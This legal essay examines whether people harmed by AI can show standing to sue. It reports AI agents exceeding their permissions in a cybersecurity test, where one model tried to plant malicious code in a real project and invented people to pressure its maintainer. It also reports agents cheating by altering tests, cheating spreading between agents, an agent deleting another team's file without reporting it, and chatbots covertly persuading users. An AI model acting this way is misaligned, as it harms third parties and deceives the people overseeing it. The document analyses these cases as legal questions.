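The resemblance also depends on whether a court looks at one manipulation or the whole series. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2025) lists undermined autonomy among four main types of algorithmic harm and points out that a single manipulation may be harmless, while a hundred can shape a person's decisions. A judge will see little resemblance between one hint about a purifier and a peeping neighbour, but may see more in eight months of hints based on a profile of the user's fears.

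### Privacy in 1890

Sunstein would fill the gap in existing law with a new right not to be manipulated. In *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025), he compares it to the right to privacy in 1890, when nobody yet knew its limits.

The comparison is historically apt, but it does not help a plaintiff in federal court today, because a right at that stage lacks the century of state-court decisions that now support the privacy torts.

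Sunstein's *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) argues for a broad moral right but warns that a legal right could easily be too vague or cover too much. Sunstein would therefore start by prohibiting the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Many victims of these practices have lost money, so they already have a concrete injury. Those who need an analogue are mostly people whose situations Sunstein treats more cautiously, including anyone in the voter's position. The Guardian essay calls the right's application to politics "a more delicate matter".

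### The buyer, the voter and the unmoved user

The Eleventh Circuit uses a strict version of the resemblance test, in which each element of the old wrong matters. The table lists the elements each user's claim would probably lack if the assistant made only true statements and mentioned its causes in passing.

| Old wrong | The buyer lacks | The voter lacks | The unmoved user lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
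| Fraud | A false statement | A false statement and lost money | A false statement, reliance and lost money |
| Undue influence | Subjection to the persuader, or special trust | The same, and a transaction to undo | The same, and any yielding to pressure |
| Infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct and severe distress | The same | The same |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | An uninvited, highly offensive intrusion | The same | The same |

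The buyer may not need any of these analogues, because she has spent $180. In a 2013 case against the department store Kohl's, the Ninth Circuit held that a shopper suffered an economic injury if false "original" prices led him to buy things he would not otherwise have bought. But in 2018 the Third Circuit held that a woman lacked standing to sue over Johnson & Johnson baby powder, which she had used up before learning of claims that it could cause cancer. The powder had worked as powder and had not made her ill, so the court thought she had received what she paid for.

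A company could use the baby-powder case against someone who is happy with her purifier. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, most readers whom a chatbot had persuaded did not behave as if they had lost anything. When offered a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, persuaded readers kept their books about as often as readers who had used the search page. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

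If a judge finds no lost money, the buyer has to argue that her harm resembles one courts already recognise. That argument would probably fail in the Eleventh Circuit and succeed in the circuits that compare kinds of harm. The doctrines of fraud and undue influence both protect people from parting with property because someone has corrupted their decision, which fairly describes what happened to her.

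The voter's decision was corrupted in the same way, but the law of fraud and undue influence mostly protects property, and he lost none. He might cite *Uzuegbunam*, where the Supreme Court mentioned the right to vote among rights that are hard to value in money. But the company did not stop him from voting, and the common law gave no damages to people who changed their minds after hearing a slanted political argument. Judges would also be reluctant to decide which political arguments bypass a person's judgment, particularly since the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. He would probably lose under either version of the test. If he had also given the landlords' association $20, that loss would put him in much the same position as the buyer.

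For a user who was exposed to AI manipulation but did not act on it, the most relevant precedent is *Pierre v. Midland Credit Management* (2022). A debt collector had written to a woman about a debt too old to win a lawsuit over, and a jury awarded the class she represented more than $350,000. The Seventh Circuit threw out the verdict because she had not paid anything or promised to. In the court's view, a misleading letter did not cause a concrete injury if it did not lead the reader to act to her own detriment.

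*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm occurs when a person changes her beliefs or behaviour to her detriment, and process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert her reasoning. In experiments with 10,101 people in three countries, how often an AI system used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A law that compensated only outcome harm would therefore miss many attempts at manipulation, even though they count as process harm.

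The common law recognises wrongs that resemble process harm. In a standard example from the law of battery, a man who kisses a sleeping woman is liable to her even though she neither wakes nor suffers any injury. But battery protects the body, and trying to influence someone's opinion of rent control seems very different from touching them without consent.

Intrusion is the remaining analogy, and it is the best argument for both the unmoved user and the voter. Both received the same covert messages, and the voter's change of opinion adds little that a court would recognise. A judge who followed *Gadelhak* closely might hear both claims if the assistant kept raising rent control unprompted, but would be less likely to if it mentioned the subject once, in answer to a question about housing.

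The 40 percent in Velez and colleagues' experiment who never saw a mention of basic income were targets only in that the chatbot had instructions about them. A federal court would almost certainly dismiss their claims, because their position is very similar to that of the consumers whose false alerts never left TransUnion's files.

### A third of the sponsored books

All three users also have to find out what happened. About six in seven of the readers whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot secretly tried to influence reported no bias. The buyer would remember asking about dust and getting sensible advice. Her account would still contain the conversation, but not the company's instructions to the assistant.

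Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. A published audit of this kind might be enough to start a lawsuit. Users in the study's covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but such a faint suspicion of bias is not enough to start one.

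Even then, the buyer would have to show that the covert persuasion caused her purchase. Salvi and colleagues ran a useful comparison in which the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8 percent of readers chose one. With hidden persuasion the figure was 40.7 percent. If the persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book, the share of these choices that it caused was

(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 0.34,

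or about a third. The other two-thirds would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. To win a civil case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss, so a reader with only these averages to rely on would lose.

The same calculation for the chatbot that did not try to hide its persuasion gives (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 0.56, just over half. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, and it would also have made each victim's case harder to prove. A plaintiff can improve on the averages with her own evidence, such as a record showing that she had decided on a different purifier until the assistant talked her out of it. She would need such evidence by trial.

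### When someone dies

When manipulation ends in death, the harm is one courts already recognise. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI companion chatbots, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with the chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it.

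In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words, and Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product and sue over defects in its design, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. The argument did not concern concrete injury.

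Judges must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had manipulated the boy or caused his death. The parties later settled, so no jury decided those questions and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges don't have to follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* began in August 2025 in a California state court, where Article III does not apply. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT drew their 16-year-old son, Adam, away from his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

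More people sued OpenAI in California in 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who says the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her medication. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of these allegations.

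If they were in federal court, these plaintiffs would have little trouble showing a concrete injury. They also don't have to prove manipulation. The pastor can win by showing that the advice was careless or the product defective, whether or not the spiritual guidance bypassed his judgment. It is harder to show that the chatbot caused the harm and that its maker is legally responsible. Causation is especially hard to prove in suicide cases because judges traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as the person's own act, which broke the causal link to the defendant's conduct.

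Wrongful-death claims fit the resemblance test poorly because the common law did not let families sue over a relative's death. An English judge stated that rule in 1808, and most American courts came to adopt it. Parliament changed it by statute in 1846, and American legislatures soon did the same. A parent's claim for a child's death is therefore largely a creation of statute. Federal judges accept the injury without comparing it to anything, since nobody doubts that a death is real.

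Lost money can make an equally large difference in much less serious cases. Two lonely men might have companion chatbots that send messages every night begging them not to leave. One man pays $20 to renew his subscription because of these messages. The other uses the free version and loses his evenings but no money. The chatbots manipulate both men in the same way, and the second may suffer more, but only the first can point to a financial loss. The second would have to convince a judge that a plea from a chatbot he chose to talk to resembles a stranger's intrusion into his home.

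## Whether harm spread across society can belong to any one plaintiff

A man who loses his evenings to a pleading chatbot can claim that loss as his own. When fake articles have made a whole town doubt the school's real notices, no resident can claim the lost trust as her own in the same way. Someone who loses two minutes a day to needless mail from other people's AI assistants has a loss of her own, but she may never learn whose software sent the mail.

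Showing that a harm resembles an old wrong is only one of the difficulties these people face in federal court. The harm may also affect everybody alike, not have happened yet, or come from so many AI systems that nobody can trace it to one developer. A statute that removes one of these obstacles may leave the others. The table compares the resident and the e-mail recipient with someone who wants a court to stop AI companies before one of their systems causes a catastrophe.

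| | Shared by everyone? | In the future? | Hard to trace to one developer? | No close analogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who no longer trusts notices | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| Recipient of needless e-mail | Widely, but each person loses her own time | No | Yes, if many assistants contribute | Partly, since unwanted messages resemble intrusion |
| Person who fears a catastrophe | Yes, but each person would lose her own life | Yes | Yes, until it happens | She needs none, because death is a physical harm |

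### A list of donors

A group of voters who opposed AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, asked the Federal Election Commission to treat it as a "political committee", which would have required it to publish its donors and campaign spending. The Commission agreed that AIPAC had spent enough to qualify but excused it because campaigning was not its main purpose. Congress had allowed "any party aggrieved" by such a decision to go to court. When the voters sued, the Commission argued that they had no injury of their own, since every voter in the country lacked the same information.

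In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the voters had standing. Justice Stephen Breyer explained that when the Court turns away a widely shared complaint, the harm is usually also abstract, such as harm to the common interest in seeing the law obeyed. Not having the list was a concrete harm because the list would have helped these voters judge candidates, and it doesn't matter how many people share a concrete harm.

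Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought this confused separate injuries to many people with one injury shared by everyone. If a defective product burns a thousand people, each has her own burn. The voters had all lost the same thing, so Scalia would have had them seek a remedy from their elected representatives instead of the courts. The e-mail recipient could meet even Scalia's stricter test because she lost two minutes of her own time, but the resident would need Justice Breyer's broader rule.

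In principle, a plaintiff can sue over a very small loss. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, quotes a 2019 Eleventh Circuit opinion under which a concrete injury need only be an "identifiable trifle". The judges in that case still held that one unwanted text message was too little, but the full Eleventh Circuit overruled them in 2023. If one text is enough, a month of needless e-mail probably is too.

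The voters in *Akins* won only the right to sue. The Court sent the dispute back to the Commission, which could still excuse AIPAC for another reason. A federal court finally ruled against the voters in 2010.

### When nobody is hiding anything

*Akins* involved particular records, an organisation that held them and a statute that arguably required their publication. A judge could have ended the voters' injury by ordering disclosure. In the town with the invented articles, the school's notices are all still on its website, but the resident has lost the ability to tell them from fakes, or the willingness to try, and no court order can restore either.

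She would also have trouble saying what anyone owed her. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), people who had asked a tenant-screening company for their files received copies that did not name the sources. The Third Circuit asked whether the law entitled them to the missing information, whether its absence had harmed them, and whether Congress wanted to prevent that kind of harm. The court found that they had standing because they could not get errors corrected at the source without knowing what the sources were. A father who ignored a genuine notice and lost a morning's pay could show harm, but not missing information, because he received everything the school had published.

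The Supreme Court came closer to a claim about the public's whole supply of information in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Social media users argued that federal officials had deprived them of things they wanted to read by pressing platforms to remove posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let every user sue over the removal of anybody's posts. To sue, a listener needs a specific connection to a particular speaker. Barrett also found that the platforms had often acted for their own reasons, so the users could not trace most removals to the government.

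Both objections also apply to the resident, even though she complains of too many false posts and those users complained of too few posts. She does have a connection to a particular speaker, the school, but nobody has stopped the school from speaking. If strangers wrote the articles with a chatbot, she can't easily trace her confusion to the chatbot's developer.

English law once punished harm to public knowledge. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone listed spreading false news to cause discord between the king and the nobility as a crime punishable by a fine and imprisonment. The crime protected the powerful more than the truth, and the First Amendment would rule out most such prosecutions in the United States today. The crime also gave ordinary readers who believed the false news no grounds to sue.

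### A ditch across the highway

Public nuisance is a better precedent. It covers unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public, traditionally the right to use a road or river or to breathe safe air. Officials normally bring the case. A private person can sue for damages only if she suffered a special injury, meaning a different kind of harm from everyone else's, not just more of it.

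The exception goes back to an English case from the 1530s about a blocked highway. Chief Justice Baldwin would have left the matter to public prosecution, because if one traveller could sue, all of them could, and the defendant would pay a hundred times for one wrong. Justice Fitzherbert answered that if a man riding at night fell with his horse into a ditch dug across the road, he could sue because he had been hurt, while everyone else had only lost the use of the road. Later judges followed Fitzherbert. The modern argument about statutory damages multiplied across a class is a version of Baldwin's worry.

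Judges have applied the special-injury rule strictly to losses that resemble epistemic degradation. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Alaska Natives settled their claims for the fish and game they could no longer harvest. They also sought damages for injury to the communal way of life built around that harvest. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim in 1997. It accepted that the spill had affected their communal life, but held that all Alaskans had the right to enjoy unspoiled nature and that the Natives' loss differed from other people's at most in degree. A court would probably reject a similar claim from a town that had lost its shared sense of what is true.

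Even a financial loss may not count as special. When part of a Manhattan office tower collapsed in 1997, the city closed the surrounding streets for weeks, and a nearby delicatessen lost customers. New York's highest court held in 2001 that the delicatessen could not sue for public nuisance, because every business in the area had lost money in the same way. So the father who lost a morning's pay could have standing in federal court but still lose a nuisance claim if a few hundred other parents lost a morning's pay too.

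Courts are also reluctant to extend public nuisance beyond land, water and air. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment the state had won against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The court reasoned that public nuisance does not cover making and selling lawful products. An AI developer would make the same argument.

If Congress let individuals sue over a polluted supply of information, they could cite public nuisance as their common-law analogue, since it covers harm to a whole community. But the common law did not let an ordinary member of the community sue for public nuisance without a special injury. The plaintiffs could reply that this rule concerns who may sue, not what kind of harm occurred, which is a reasonable reading in the circuits that compare harms instead of elements. They would still have to overcome the rule against generalized grievances,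 which serves much the same purpose as the special-injury rule.

### Five steps to a wiretap

Future harm raises a separate problem, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law allowed the government to monitor foreigners abroad without showing a court that each one was a suspect. American lawyers, journalists and human rights workers often spoke to people the government was likely to monitor, and they sued to have the law struck down. The Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

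Justice Samuel Alito counted five things that would have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose to rely on this law instead of its other powers, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch one to which a plaintiff was a party. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance, independent of the rest, the chance of all five would be

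0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk to their contacts in person, and they argued that this cost was already an injury. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money on a danger that isn't certainly impending.

The standard is not absolute. In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the following year it stated the two tests as alternatives. It has never explained how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

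*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues that judges shouldn't require a minimum probability of injury. Article III doesn't set one, courts struggle to estimate probabilities, and the probability depends on how someone describes the injury. A customer whose data a shop has leaked may have only a slight chance of suffering identity theft. But if the law treats wrongful exposure to that risk as a harm in itself, her injury is certain, because the exposure has already happened. The article argues that judges should, within modest limits, use the statute or tort behind the claim to decide which injury counts.

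On this view, *Clapper* matters only in a narrow group of cases. Its plaintiffs could not show that the government had applied the surveillance law to them, and secrecy made it hard for anyone to find out. Someone who has installed an AI agent with a known flaw is in a different position, because she is plainly exposed to a danger and only the outcome is uncertain. But someone who merely suspects that a company has used a flawed agent on her data is in much the same position as the *Clapper* plaintiffs.

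The article accepts the injury requirement and presents its framework as consistent with *TransUnion*, though it concedes some conflict with the Court's statements in particular cases. The conflict is sharpest over damages. If a statute defined exposure to an unsafe AI system as an injury and set damages for it, a judge would probably say that Congress had tried to enact an injury into existence. The argument works better for injunctions, which *TransUnion* still allows when the risk is serious enough. To decide which risks meet that standard, a judge could sensibly look to the law that prohibits the conduct.

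### Suing to stop the end of the world

AI executives increasingly say that their own technology could threaten humanity. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considered whether, if they are right, anyone can sue to stop the technology before disaster strikes. According to the headline, the lawyers' answer was "Not So Fast".

Federal judges have already dismissed a suit over a feared threat to everyone on Earth. Two men asked a court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, before physicists switched it on. They feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the planet. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. It added that an order against the US government would not have removed the danger, because a European organisation had built the collider and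 ran it.

The fear of AI has better support than the fear of the collider did, partly because the people building AI share it, whereas the physicists at the collider had said the machine was safe. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a California state court for four nonprofit groups, cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

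A 25 percent chance of disaster is not "certainly impending", but most people would call it substantial. However, Amodei's figure covers AI in general and a range of bad outcomes, and it has no date. To have standing, a plaintiff suing one company needs to show a substantial and reasonably imminent risk that this company's system will injure her, and nobody can estimate that risk with any confidence.

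*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* would largely replace the separate demand for imminence with ripeness, a doctrine that lets a court postpone a dispute until the facts are clear enough to decide it. Ripeness would work badly for AI catastrophe if the facts become clear only when it is too late to prevent the harm. The article more usefully suggests asking what the underlying law forbids. If Congress prohibited training certain systems without a safety review and gave people a right to that protection, a judge would at least know which risk Congress had found unacceptable. Without such a statute, the plaintiff has to find an older law that fits.

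Suing over a danger before it does any damage has a traditional precedent. Some English and early American courts treated a large store of gunpowder near houses as a nuisance before anything had exploded. A neighbour was in more danger than the rest of the town, which made her a natural plaintiff. A worldwide catastrophe would put nobody in more danger than everyone else, so the special-injury rule would exclude all plaintiffs.

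The Supreme Court once let people who feared a catastrophe sue on the basis of a small but certain harm. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. The Court gave them standing because the plants would warm the lakes they used and release a little radiation, not because of the chance of a meltdown. People who live beside a noisy data centre might have a similar injury. But the *Duke Power* plaintiffs could challenge a law without which the plants would not have gone ahead, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for AI.

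The four nonprofits avoided these rules by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a state court in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on that date, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

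Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that a doctors' association could count staff time spent countering an insurer's policy as a loss. A group that pays people to respond to dangerous AI might use that ruling. Federal law is stricter. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against the defendant's actions.

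Hetzscholdt seems right that the groups have assembled good evidence that advanced AI is dangerous but will find it much harder to prove that the law authorises this order. The complaint's most concrete example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face could sue over the break-in without any new theory of injury, but it would have no particular reason to ask a court to freeze the industry.

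The remedy is also a problem, because an order against these companies would not bind developers outside the case, including foreign ones. Federal law doesn't require a complete cure. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though a win would have slowed climate change only slightly. But a plaintiff suing AI companies would still have to show that stopping them would reduce the danger rather than just let another developer take the lead.

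### The maintainer who refused

Some harm from misaligned AI has already reached real people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused.

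AISI (2026) later wrote that "no real-world harm was caused", although its first report mentioned that some actions had a "limited real-world effect". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model's unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations" in nine of its 43 runs. These statements are compatible if "harm" means something like a compromised computer, but standing doesn't require anything that serious.

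The maintainer probably has a concrete injury, if a small one, because dealing with the attack on the project took time. The Seventh Circuit held in 2018 that customers of the bookseller Barnes & Noble had standing after thieves stole their card details, partly because sorting out the consequences had taken them time. The attack on the maintainer's project was also already under way, whereas the government might never have monitored the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

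It is less clear what the maintainer could sue for. The maintainer didn't fall for the lie, which rules out fraud. Pressure from invented people might resemble intrusion upon seclusion, but someone who runs a public project invites strangers to propose changes. A statute that prohibited AI agents from posing as people and let their targets sue would give the maintainer a claim, with the lost time as the injury.

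GitHub, which hosts the project, would be a more ordinary plaintiff. It confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of service, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind. That work took staff time, which costs money, and courts have long heard lawsuits over broken agreements.

The finding of no harm ends any claim for damages by the people who use the software. The malicious code never reached them, and under *TransUnion* a plaintiff cannot collect damages for a risk that never materialized. One member of the public opened some of the agent's code, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment, so it did no damage.

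The maintainer might prefer a court order to prevent a repetition. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom the police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It found similar results with other companies' models. This is good evidence that an AI agent will do something similar to somebody, but it doesn't show that the same maintainer is likely to be the target. AISI has also said it will restrict internet access in these tests.

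Choosing a defendant is also awkward. AISI left the internet connection open, switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in some runs set up the task so badly that the agent wrongly believed the task had no legitimate solution. But AISI is part of the British government, and American courts generally cannot hear suits against it. An exception covers some wrongs that cause injury or loss in the United States, but it excludes claims based on deceit. Anthropic has no such immunity, though it would blame AISI's choices. The maintainer could answer that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and that the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. That answer is probably enough to show that the injury is "fairly traceable" to Anthropic, which is an easier standard to meet than proof of liability.

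All this assumes that the maintainer wants to sue. If the maintainer lost three hours of work worth $100 an hour to the attack, no lawyer would take the case for a share of $300.

### Whose agent cheated

Most complaints about AI agents concern smaller problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning they involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. People seldom post about a wasted minute, so the real proportion of trivial incidents is probably higher. Most users who suffered a severe incident could sue over an ordinary loss, such as destroyed work. The other incidents add up to a harm spread across many people.

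Many of these agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that is supposed to repair a program might instead alter the test that checks the program, so that its work passes with the fault still there. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

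When many agents work together, one developer's agent may learn to cheat from another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If cheating spreads this way between agents from different companies, and one of them then destroys a stranger's records, each developer can blame the other, and both can blame the business that put the agents together.

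State courts have dealt with untraceable products before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with a tumour sued over a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court let her recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove it hadn't made the pills.

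That worked because the pills were all alike. AI agents are not, as Gray Swan's rates show. Suppose one company supplies 90 percent of the agents in use and they cheat 0.8 percent of the time, while a rival supplies 10 percent and they cheat 18.6 percent of the time. The rival's share of all the cheating is

(0.10 × 18.6) / (0.10 × 18.6 + 0.90 × 0.8) ≈ 0.72,

yet under *Sindell* it would pay for a tenth of the damage. A court could weight each company's share by its cheating rate, but it would need rates for ordinary work instead of tests. It would also have to extend a doctrine that many states have declined to adopt.

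### Paying for honest work

Customers can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming that they overpaid. In 2011, the Seventh Circuit heard a case about Aqua Dots, a children's craft toy whose beads turned into a dangerous sedative if swallowed. The plaintiffs were parents whose children had not been harmed. The court held that they had standing because they had paid more for the toy than they would have if they had known of the risk. A plaintiff who has lost money doesn't need to find a traditional analogue for the harm, and these parents had already lost theirs when they bought the toy. Each had paid her own money to an identifiable seller.

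The same argument would work for an agent whose maker implied that it did honest work. As a rough illustration, suppose a customer pays $200 a month, each cheated task is worthless to her, and her agent cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's tests. The middle column below multiplies the price by the cheating rate. The last column gives the chance that the agent cheats at least once in 20 tasks. If the tasks are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰, where *r* is the cheating rate.

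| Model | Cheating rate | Overpayment per month | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $1.60 | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $16.00 | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $37.20 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $125.60 | Over 99.9% |

At $16 a month each, a million customers would lose $192 million in a year. No customer would sue alone over a loss that small, but together they could bring a substantial class action. No class member has to show what her own agent did on a particular day, because the claim is that the product was worth less to everyone who bought it.

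Not every court accepts that reasoning. In *Wallace v. ConAgra Foods* (2014), people who had bought Hebrew National hot dogs alleged that some of the meat was not kosher, though the label said it was. The Eighth Circuit found no injury, since the buyers couldn't show that their own packets contained non-kosher meat. That objection is weaker when the product is an AI agent, because a customer uses the same agent many times. Even with GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that it cheats at least once passes 50 percent after about 90 tasks.

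In *Kerin v. Titeflex* (2014), a homeowner said he had overpaid for gas piping that lightning might puncture. The First Circuit dismissed the case because he had not given it enough facts to assess the risk. Published cheating rates would help a plaintiff with that problem. But the rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so a developer would argue that real customers see less cheating. A claim about cheating would also need an advertisement, or at least a common understanding that the agent does what it reports. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed against Anthropic over how much use its most expensive Claude subscriptions allow. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

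The claim depends on customers not knowing about the cheating. A developer could protect itself from future claims by publishing the cheating rate on its website, even if its agents kept cheating. Gray Swan's tracker may have a similar effect, since a customer who subscribes after December 2026 could have looked up the rate. A refund can also end a case. In the Aqua Dots litigation, the parents had standing, but the Seventh Circuit upheld a ruling that they could not sue as a class because the toy's distributor was already giving refunds.

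An overpayment claim also measures the harm by the price of the product. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If that happened between two companies, the one that lost its file could not have overpaid for the agent, because it had not paid for it at all. It would have to sue over the file itself, once it had worked out what had happened. People who use a free version could not claim overpayment either, however much damage the agent does.

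The e-mail assistant is the hardest case for this theory. Its owner can ask for some of his money back if the extra messages annoy him. But if they bring him more customers, he has received more than he paid for, and nobody can ask for a refund.

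## State courts and statutes written to satisfy the rule

Article III does not bind state courts, so someone who loses two minutes a day to other people's e-mail assistants may still be able to sue in one. Many people with complaints about chatbots already start in state court. If state judges will hear the claims that federal judges turn away, the resemblance test affects which court people use more than whether they can sue.

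Justice Thomas suggested in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might be pyrrhic, because Congress could still give consumers rights, state judges could enforce them, and the company could no longer move such cases to federal court. State judges can't refuse a federal claim merely because they dislike the law it rests on. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), Rhode Island's courts turned away a car buyer whose dealer had charged $210 more than federal price controls allowed, and the Supreme Court told them to hear the case.

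The argument is stronger still for claims under state law. Hua points out that privacy disputes have traditionally belonged in state courts and that at least ten states protect privacy in their constitutions. A state legislature that writes a privacy statute probably expects people to sue under it in the state's own courts, so Hua thinks losing access to federal court matters less for a state statute than for a federal one.

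Some plaintiffs, however, can't sue in state court. Congress gave federal courts exclusive power over copyright cases, so the publishers in *Raw Story*, who sued OpenAI over missing copyright information, can't take the same claim to a state court. Whether other plaintiffs can sue in state court depends on what their state requires.

### A thumbprint at Six Flags

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited Six Flags Great America, an amusement park near Chicago, on a school trip. The park scanned his thumb to activate a season pass his mother had bought online. When he came home, she asked for the paperwork, but there wasn't any. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to explain in writing what it is collecting and for how long, and to get written consent.

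Nobody had stolen or misused the thumbprint. The Act lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue, and Six Flags argued that a person is aggrieved only if the violation caused him actual harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The court had said a century earlier that a person is aggrieved when someone invades his legal rights. It also reasoned in *Rosenbach* that making people wait for further harm would defeat the Act's purpose, since nobody can replace a thumbprint. Six Flags later settled for $36 million.

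If Illinois enacted the imagined statute on pleading chatbots and used the same wording, the lonely man would have roughly the right that Thomas wanted federal courts to recognise.

Federal judges decide separately for each duty in the Illinois Act whether a plaintiff can sue in federal court. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a call-centre worker sued over a vending machine that took payment by fingerprint. The Seventh Circuit held that she could sue in federal court over the company's failure to get her consent, because it had taken her fingerprint without telling her what she was giving up. She could not sue there over its failure to publish a policy on deleting the data, which the court treated as a duty to the public, so that claim had to go back to state court.

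### What other states require

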